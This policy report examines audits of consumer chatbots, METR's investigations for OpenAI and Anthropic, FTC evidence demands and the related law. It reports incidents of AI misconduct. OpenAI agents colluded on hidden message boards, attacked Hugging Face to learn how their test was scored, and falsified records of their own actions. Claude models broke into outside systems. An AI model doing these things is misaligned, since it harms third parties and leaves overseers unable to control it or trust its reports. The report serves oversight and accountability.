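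Under the accord, the companies will largely check themselves. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that later demanded incident reports, is responsible for carrying out the accord and may let the industry set up its own standards body.

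The most useful promise is an outside audit, but its value depends on what the auditor examines and who reads the report. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without checking whether those procedures protect children. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signers accepted that writing the steps into law might eventually make sense.

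As with any public promise, the FTC could treat a company's false statement about these audits as deceptive if the company described its compliance in specific terms.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking for harm

Companies have a reason not to study whether their products cause harm, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's own moderation scores and test results, and New Mexico used Meta's internal emails. Court filings that became public in November 2025 allege that Meta stopped a study after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed.

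This problem is worse for chatbots than for many products, because a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly will almost always find some dangerous replies it cannot eliminate. A manufacturer can replace a faulty brake and record that the defect is gone, but even a careful chatbot maker builds up a file of known failures.

In a negligence case, plaintiffs generally cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was at fault, so OpenAI's parental controls would not by themselves show that it had been negligent toward Adam Raine. Courts usually don't extend this protection to tests that showed the improvement was needed.

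But not testing is a poor defense. A company can be negligent over a danger it should have known about, and it cannot substantiate a safety claim with tests it never ran. Not knowing about a danger mainly helps a company avoid punitive damages, which in California usually require proof that it consciously disregarded the danger. A company that finds a serious problem and fixes it also prevents injuries and the resulting lawsuits. Companies therefore have the most incentive to avoid testing when they make no specific safety claims and expect a fix to be expensive.

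The evidence is mixed on whether the threat of liability discourages chatbot makers from studying harm and disclosing what they find. OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress two months after the Raine family sued, so the threat has not stopped it from disclosing anything at all. Chub AI and Nomi could not tell Australia's regulator how often their filters made mistakes. Legal caution could explain why they lacked those figures, but so could a tiny staff or a lack of interest in safety. Outsiders also cannot tell how many studies companies decided not to run.

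Mandatory testing removes much of a company's choice about whether to test. If every company must test for self-harm, a company with no results violates the rule, and careful companies no longer produce evidence that less careful competitors can avoid producing. This argument is convincing only if the rules are more specific than California's SB 1119, which lets the company choose the tests. A stronger rule would set the subjects, the length and minimum number of conversations, and the records the company must keep.

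Lawmakers could instead stop plaintiffs from using safety studies in court. American hospitals have similar protection for some safety analyses they share with approved organizations, although patients can still obtain their medical records. Protecting chatbot studies this way might encourage more candid research, but it could also prevent families like the Raines from learning when a company discovered a danger. Mandatory testing is the better starting point because it produces evidence that the people who were harmed can still use.

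## Outside auditors and evaluators

If a law required companies to test their chatbots for self-harm risks, each company would still run the test and report its own score. In third-party assurance, an outside body does that work or checks it. The best-known outside body, the nonprofit METR, mostly studies what advanced AI agents can do on their own, which has little bearing on the risks to a teenager who confides in a chatbot.

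### Four kinds of outside check

Model evaluators give a model tasks or prompts and score what it does. A process auditor examines whether a company followed the law or its own safety procedures. A certification body compares a company's management system with a published standard, and a product reviewer grades the finished app for potential users.

| Kind | Who usually pays | Access | Standard | Who sees the result | What it supports about harm to consumers |
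|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Donors, a government or the developer | The model, often before release | The evaluator's own tests | The developer, and often the public in summary | How the model behaves on those tests |
| Process audit | The company | Records, staff and internal systems | A law or the company's own policy | The company, often a regulator, and sometimes the public in summary | Whether the company looked for harm and acted on it |
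| Certification | The company | Policies, records and staff | A published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The company gets the report; the public sees a certificate | That the company has procedures for managing risk |
| Product rating | The reviewer's donors, partners or readers | The public app | The reviewer's own criteria | Everyone | How the app treated the test accounts |

Model evaluations can be very narrow. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it through the developer interface on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. These results help in judging whether AI could automate research, but they don't show how the model responds to a distressed user.

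Process audits are the kind that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires and that California's SB 1119 will require from 2029.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous replies, so a company could be certified even if its chatbot often gives them.

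Certification failed to catch fraud at PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer that was secretly using industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine the implants, unless it had evidence that something was wrong. An auditor who checks only a chatbot maker's records could similarly miss a filter that doesn't work.

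### Ratings for parents

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, rates AI products on a scale from minimal to unacceptable risk. Its reviewers open accounts as a teenager would, try prepared prompts and hold longer conversations. Its testers found that ChatGPT's parental alerts failed on newly linked accounts. The reviewers don't need a company's permission, so the company cannot redact what they publish. But they cannot see how many real emergencies the software detected, so a company can argue that the test accounts were unusual.

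The organization gets its money from donations, grants and partnerships with companies, including some it reviews. In January 2026 it and OpenAI, one of its funders, jointly backed a proposed California ballot measure on children's use of AI, but later that year it gave ChatGPT its worst rating.

Ratings can lead companies to change their products. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published standardized crash ratings for new cars in Europe since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because they want strong ratings. A Volvo earned four stars within months of the first results, after carmakers had complained that no car could.

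Chatbot reviews are harder to compare than car crash ratings because every car goes through the same crash, while each chatbot reviewer writes its own prompts and decides what counts as harmful. A parent cannot tell whether a chatbot that one group rated "unacceptable" is worse than one that gave harmful replies 41% of the time in another group's test.

### One investigation, from scope to publication

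After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and the work in unusual detail.

METR and OpenAI agreed on July 29 on seven questions for METR to answer. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes.

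It also limited the dates to June 26 through July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that almost all of the evidence came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and compromised more of the company's own systems after July 13. METR did not investigate the earlier activity or the later compromises.

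Three investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that used the message board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators spent six days on site and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

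METR then checked whether the broader set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity. A consumer auditor could do the same with 100 self-harm emergencies reported by parents, hospitals or police, counting how many appear in the company's own records.

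The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. METR warns that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and might have lied. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

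The report, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the software scored their test. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

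METR's findings describe what happened and do not give OpenAI a pass or fail. None of METR's seven questions covered consumers or asked whether agents had exposed users' data. In September, OpenAI disclosed that rogue agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites at least 53 times, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026).

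A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, can subpoena evidence and decides for itself what to publish. Manufacturers help as technical advisers, and federal law makes cooperating less risky for them by keeping the board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages. A similar board for chatbots could investigate a death without an invitation from the company.

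### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic also asked METR to investigate after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, the agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

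Anthropic found a fourth incident while preparing for the investigation. In July, it had reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling files for METR in August, it noticed transcripts that the search had missed, and the fourth incident was among them. The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after more analysis it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way. A regulator that had accepted the July account would have been wrong about both the number of incidents and their cause.

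Outside testers can also create risks. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where internet access had been left open by mistake. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

METR did a longer study at Anthropic on a different question, whether AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic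 removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The terms of METR's reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written with much less access and under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication.

| Engagement | Access | Company's power over the text | How the company used it |
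|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact non-public information | Limited verbatim extracts to 30 and removed some figures |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto publication or redact any part | Made no redactions |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | More than eleven weeks, interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

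The evaluators with the most access could publish the smallest share of what they saw. This is normal in financial auditing, where investors rely on the auditor's opinion without reading the client's ledgers, but it requires more trust in the auditor. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on the missing material, which is a sensible safeguard.

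METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is better evidence of its independence than any written policy on conflicts of interest. In May, METR (2026) said that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

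### Why the FTC is interested in METR

The FTC planned to request information from METR as part of its investigation of AI companies, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026). The FTC has given no public reason. By early December, neither the agency nor METR appears to have confirmed that METR had received a demand, and METR does not appear to have commented on the investigation.

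The most likely reason is that METR, which Capelouto and Gold describe as a "prominent safety watchdog", holds evidence about the developers. OpenAI has the right to redact the public report, but the FTC could still demand the private version with all the extracts.

The agency may also want to know whether developers described METR's work accurately. A company could be making a deceptive claim if it told customers its chatbot had passed an independent audit when METR had only tested the chatbot's programming ability. To try to prevent this confusion, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

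The incident investigations are a less certain explanation. According to Constantin, an FTC official told the New York Post that the agency had opened its inquiry before the Hugging Face attack in July, but also that the chairman had started it "a few weeks" before September 30. The two statements are hard to reconcile.

If developers expect the FTC to demand notes from evaluators such as METR, they may share less with those evaluators, at least while outside access remains voluntary.

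### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models at public expense. Developers give them access by agreement, often before release, and neither body was set up with power to block a product. The results go to the government and the developer, and the public usually sees a summary.

Both concentrate on national security. Britain founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasize threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name and a similar focus. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September, it examined their performance, cost, security and repetition of Chinese government narratives, but not how they treat users in distress.

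The British institute has done somewhat more on ordinary use. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that about a third of UK adults surveyed said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Its researchers also worked on the trials of relationship-seeking chatbots by Kirk and colleagues. This research is valuable, but a parent or a regulator can't learn from it whether a particular app is safe.

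Governments could extend this work fairly cheaply because the institutes already have early access to models. The institutes could add long conversations with simulated teenagers to their tests and share the results with Ofcom or the FTC. Because a bad result could then lead to a fine, developers might offer less access, so the law would probably have to require access.

### The proposal for assurance levels

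*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much deeper audits than developers accept today. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and three co-authors work at METR. They therefore know the field well but also have a stake in its growth.

Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. The proposal's list of risks includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, so an auditor who followed it could not exclude the harms at issue in the Raine case as outside the scope of frontier safety.

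The proposal grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the findings:

- At level 1, the best practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak about one system.
- At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company.
- At level 3, they accept still fewer of the company's assumptions.
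- At level 4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. METR's November study at Anthropic had the deep access of level 2, but it covered one risk rather than the whole company.

For a consumer chatbot, a level 1 auditor might report how well it answered a set of crisis prompts. A level 2 auditor could also ask for the failed parental alerts and interview the staff who set the threshold for sending them. A high level would not mean that the chatbot was safe, since a level 2 audit could establish quite reliably that it was dangerous.

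The paper also recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change, for example after an update. A certificate that lasts for years fits that rule poorly.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient one. They would also make people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

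Good experimental evidence supports changing who pays auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the study cannot isolate the effect of the payment method.

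METR's standard policy is already to take no payment for such assessments, although Deutscher wrote that Anthropic had "hired" it. METR says that donations fund it and that it discloses any conflict of interest it cannot remove. It still depends on companies for access, and they can decline to invite it back. A regulator could solve the problems of both payment and access by collecting fees from chatbot makers, assigning the auditors and guaranteeing them access.

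### Whether there are enough auditors

The business coalition that opposed California's SB 1119 argued that too few people can audit AI. This is partly true. A single evaluator, METR, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is partnering with the British institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program, audit teams drawn from several organizations, and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. They also want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, which would give new firms a reason to enter the market.

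The work may not require many people, though. METR's study at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If each of the thirteen companies that received the attorneys general's 2025 letter needed four studies of that size a year, about 30 people could do them all. Finding 30 people with the right mix of technical and clinical knowledge would be harder, but that doesn't justify waiting many years.

Audit requirements can take effect before there are enough auditors, as happened with medical devices in Europe. A 2017 law tightened the requirements for the bodies that certify devices, and too few of them qualified in time. In 2023, with hospitals at risk of shortages, the EU postponed the main deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Lawmakers could avoid a similar delay by requiring audits of the most widely used chatbots first and adding others as the number of auditors grows.

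### Agreeing on a standard

A financial auditor can check a company's books against accounting rules, but there is no accepted limit on how often a chatbot may fail a suicidal user. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron.

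Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect with auditors in countries that barred its inspectors. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

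A standard can also be too predictable. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group funded by car insurers, began testing crashes that hit the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating. The carmakers had prepared for the crash they expected, much as Chinese companies prepare for the government's filing test. The auditing proposal would let auditors choose their own measures and protect the criteria from gaming.

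### Trade secrets and private chats

Developers worry that auditors will leak valuable information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, or having AI summarize what auditors are not allowed to read. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists who test their computer security.

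Trade secrets are a weaker objection to audits of consumer harm than to research like METR's. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A count of the suicide warning signs a chatbot missed would hardly help a competitor train a better model, though it would embarrass the company.

Users' privacy is the harder problem, because an auditor has to read what a teenager wrote to judge whether an alert should have gone out. The company could remove names, let clinicians read a random sample on its premises, and allow the auditors to take away only the counts.

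## How companies contest demands for evidence

An AI company needs a legal reason to withhold evidence from the FTC, although it can choose not to invite an outside auditor. It can respond to an FTC demand by negotiating with the agency's staff, petitioning the commissioners to limit or quash (cancel) the demand, refusing and waiting for the FTC to go to court, or suing first. Companies can also challenge a law that requires them to produce evidence, usually by arguing that the law violates free speech or, if it is a state law, that federal law overrides it.

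| Route | Deadline | Who decides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | First meeting within 14 days | FTC staff | Staff may keep asking for more |
| Petition to limit or quash | 20 days, or the date for answering if earlier | The commissioners, within 40 days | The petition becomes public |
| Refuse and wait | None | A federal court, if the FTC asks it to enforce the demand | The FTC may sue over the suspected violation instead |
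| Sue first | None fixed | A federal court | The court will usually call the suit premature |

### Negotiating, petitioning and refusing

A company that wants to petition against an FTC demand for evidence must negotiate first. The FTC's procedural rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), require the company to bring people who understand its records to the first meeting. If the company doesn't raise an objection there, the commissioners will normally refuse to consider it later.

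Negotiations over a demand can take a long time. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, received a demand from the FTC in May 2025. By its own account, it handed over more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten working sessions, and FTC staff still wanted more, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

While the commissioners consider a petition, the company can withhold the disputed material but must produce the rest. If OpenAI and Anthropic received their October demands on the day the FTC sent them, they had until November 3 to petition, unless staff gave them longer. No petition from either company appears to have become public by early December.

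A public petition against an FTC demand reveals which questions a company does not want to answer. The agency that issued the demand also rules on the petition, and the commissioners rejected NewsGuard's. Filing can still be worthwhile, because a court may later refuse to hear objections that the company never raised with the FTC.

A company can also refuse and wait, since the FTC rarely asks a court to enforce a demand. The FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists one case to enforce a subpoena or demand and 51 in which the agency was defending itself, including suits to stop FTC action. But FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that if he had enough evidence of a violation, he would sue without waiting for a company's answers, according to MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*. The company would then lose its chance to explain itself before the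 complaint became public.

The FTC can also require a company to choose people to testify on its behalf. They must testify about what the company knows or can reasonably find out, and their answers bind the company. If asked when the company learned of a weak safeguard, an executive chosen this way could not avoid the question by saying that another team had handled it.

### The standard courts apply

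Courts require little of the FTC when it demands evidence. Under *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), Congress must have authorized the investigation, its purpose must be lawful and the documents must be relevant. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court added that the FTC can investigate on suspicion, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. A company that objects to a demand's breadth usually has to show that answering would seriously disrupt its business, which would be difficult for a company as large as OpenAI.

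OpenAI or Anthropic might argue that a model breaking into a stranger's website is not a consumer matter. That could be a good defense if the FTC sued, but it is a weak reason to withhold documents, because courts generally let an agency investigate whether it has jurisdiction. Ferguson used this reasoning in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* against the American Academy of Pediatrics, a nonprofit association of doctors that said the FTC had no power over it. He noted that the agency can send a demand to any "legal entity", so METR's nonprofit status would not excuse it from answering one.

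### When a court will block a demand as retaliation

The recipient of an FTC demand normally cannot challenge it in court until the agency seeks to enforce it. Media Matters, a nonprofit media watchdog, won an exception. In November 2023 it had reported that advertisements on X, which Elon Musk owns, appeared next to antisemitic posts. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. In May 2025 the FTC also demanded records, including information about its editorial methods, finances and contacts with similar groups.

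To prove retaliation, a recipient must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the agency's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response. A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025, and the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) left that order in place. The FTC disputed only causation at that stage. The appeals court relied on several facts:

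- The demand followed almost two years of lawsuits and investigations, and courts had already blocked both states' demands as probable retaliation.
- The FTC asked about editorial decisions and did not state what conduct or law it was investigating, as the statute requires.
- While seeking the chairmanship, Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts.
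- He had then hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters.

Media Matters could sue early because the demand was already hurting it. Other groups had stopped working with it, and its editors had held back a story about the FTC.

The court stressed that these facts were unusual and that its decision was preliminary. The FTC could still have won by showing that it would have sent the demand anyway. In his dissent, Judge Justin Walker pointed out that the agency had sent 17 demands in the same investigation and that the 2023 article did not mention the FTC.

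The appeals court never made a final ruling. In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters, NewsGuard and a third group after settling related claims against advertisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). Media Matters (2026) says the agency also agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand.

Medical groups that support gender-affirming care for minors have had similar success. In May 2026 a judge blocked demands to two of them, finding that the groups would probably prove retaliation (Wolfe, 2026). In *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission*, the FTC withdrew its demand to the pediatricians in June, a month after a hearing and before any ruling (Hefter, 2026).

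But blocking a demand does not prevent a lawsuit. The FTC withdrew one of the blocked demands and pursued an enforcement action in Texas with a group of states, according to the FTC's *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026).

The Supreme Court has also made it easier to challenge state demands. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a religious nonprofit for information about its donors. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the group could sue in federal court because the subpoena had already injured its right of association. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) reports that the vote was 9-0 and that no state court had yet ordered the group to comply. The ruling did not decide whether the subpoena was valid, according to Barnes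 & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges*.

An AI company would need to show a comparable injury. Having to hand over safety tests does not obviously stop anyone from speaking, though it may be expensive and embarrassing.

### Whether the 2026 AI investigation is retaliation

On the day the FTC confirmed its demands for testimony, Anthropic warned investors of disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to bear out the warning. Anthropic was the only company the FTC named as a recipient of the demands.

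The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude from its supply chain, and a divided appeals court panel allowed the exclusion. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The FTC is investigating companies including Anthropic over what it describes as possible harm to consumers. It has not said publicly which practice it suspects, but the *Commerce and Trade* title of the U.S. Code requires it to tell the companies.

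On the public evidence, a retaliation claim by Anthropic would be much weaker than Media Matters'. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed serious security incidents, which gave the agency an ordinary reason to ask about their safeguards and marketing. A warning in an investor filing is also poor evidence of an official's motive, because companies use these filings to list every risk they can foresee. Anthropic would need evidence closer to Ferguson's statements in the Media Matters case, such as messages showing that officials had singled it out for its public positions. The timing of the testimony demands could support such a claim but would not prove it.

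### Free speech and compulsory risk assessments

Companies have a stronger free speech argument against laws that make them write about harm than against demands for documents they already have. Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are the main precedents.

The first, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before offering a feature that children were likely to use, an online business had to write a report on how the feature might harm them, for example by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued. In August 2024 the court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made businesses give opinions about harm to children and pushed them to censor lawful material for the state. The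 court applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided that September, the court considered a law that made large social media companies report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state defended the law as a transparency measure, but the court held that these reports, too, probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects.

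The third case concerned whether a chatbot's replies are speech at all. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in her home state over her son's death, and later settled. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that stage, and let most of the suit continue. She allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech.

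Companies can raise some of the same objections to California's SB 1119 as to the Design Code, because deciding whether a chatbot could cause a child "severe" emotional harm involves judgment. California can answer that a company would be assessing its own product, not strangers' posts, and summarizing its own test results. The state should not rely heavily on the assessments being private, because the Design Code's reports were confidential too.

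*Garcia* would only partly help California. If a chatbot's output is not protected speech, pressing a company to change it is not censorship, and one of the main objections in *NetChoice* would no longer apply. But requiring a risk assessment could still be compelled speech, because people at the company write it.

A law that required companies to report facts would be easier to defend in court, because courts apply a more lenient test to factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product than to compelled opinions. For example, a law could require every company to run the same 1,000 crisis conversations and report how many ended with a referral to help. Such a rule would also produce better evidence than SB 1119, because regulators could compare companies.

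Later decisions have not settled the matter. In February 2025 California agreed not to enforce the reporting requirements that X had challenged. In March a district judge blocked the whole Design Code, and the state appealed. In September, in a different NetChoice case, the Ninth Circuit left most of California's limits on personalized feeds for minors in place. Rules about a product's design may therefore survive more easily than rules requiring reports. The parties settled Garcia's suit before an appeals court could decide whether chatbot output is speech.

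### Federal attempts to override state rules

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers excessive. It created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws and made an exception for child safety, Inside Investigator reported. The exception limits which state laws the administration will ask Congress to override, but does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must keep complying unless a court or Congress intervenes.

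The order also required the FTC to explain how federal consumer law applies when a state makes companies alter an AI model's truthful answers. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the policy statement the agency proposed on July 1, 2026. The FTC reasoned that consumers expect AI systems to aim for the truth, so a company that secretly steers answers toward ideological goals may deceive them, even if it does so to comply with state law. The proposal singled out Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination. The FTC took comments until July 31 but set no date for a final version.

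Even a final policy statement would not bind courts. The FTC's theory depends on consumers not knowing about the steering, so a company could avoid the conflict simply by complying with the state law and telling them. The theory also has little to do with most child safety rules. Referring a user to a crisis line does not distort a fact, and New York's ban on flattering minors might make some answers more truthful.

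Congress could override state rules much more decisively, but has so far resisted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 37 attorneys general urged Congress to reject another attempt to override state laws, and lawmakers left the provision out of the annual defense bill. The White House published new recommendations in March 2026, but as of early December Congress does not appear to have passed a general law overriding state AI rules.

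The effect of a federal law overriding state rules would depend on its wording. A law that displaced only rules written specifically for AI could end SB 1119's assessments and audits but leave most of the October suits against OpenAI intact, since those rest mainly on general consumer law.

### Trade secrets and chat logs

A company cannot refuse an FTC demand just because the answer contains a trade secret. It may withhold privileged material and anything a statute protects, but it must hand over the rest without redactions. If the company believes the FTC is mishandling the material, it can ask a federal court to order the agency's custodian to follow the law.

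The rules also let the FTC demand electronic media for testing. Staff might use this power to seek access to a retired model such as GPT-4o, though it is unclear whether a court would agree that the rules cover AI models. The company would resist handing over a copy. Letting investigators test the model on the company's servers would be a reasonable compromise.

Chat logs raise a different problem because they contain users' secrets. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, bars many communications services from disclosing the contents of users' messages in response to a civil demand. It is unclear how the law applies to chatbots. An email provider carries messages to other people, but ChatGPT users write to OpenAI's own product. A regulator could therefore argue that OpenAI is the recipient, and the law lets a recipient consent to disclosure. Getting the user's consent would be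 simpler.

A copyright case shows how a company can produce logs on a large scale. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI wanted to see how ChatGPT had used their work. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that almost all the conversations were irrelevant and that producing them would invade users' privacy. A protective order restricted who could read the conversations.

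Removing names may not be enough to hide a user's identity. A teenager might mention a school, a coach and a recent death in the family, which together could identify them. Software can remove such details, but it may also delete facts an investigator needs, such as the user's age.

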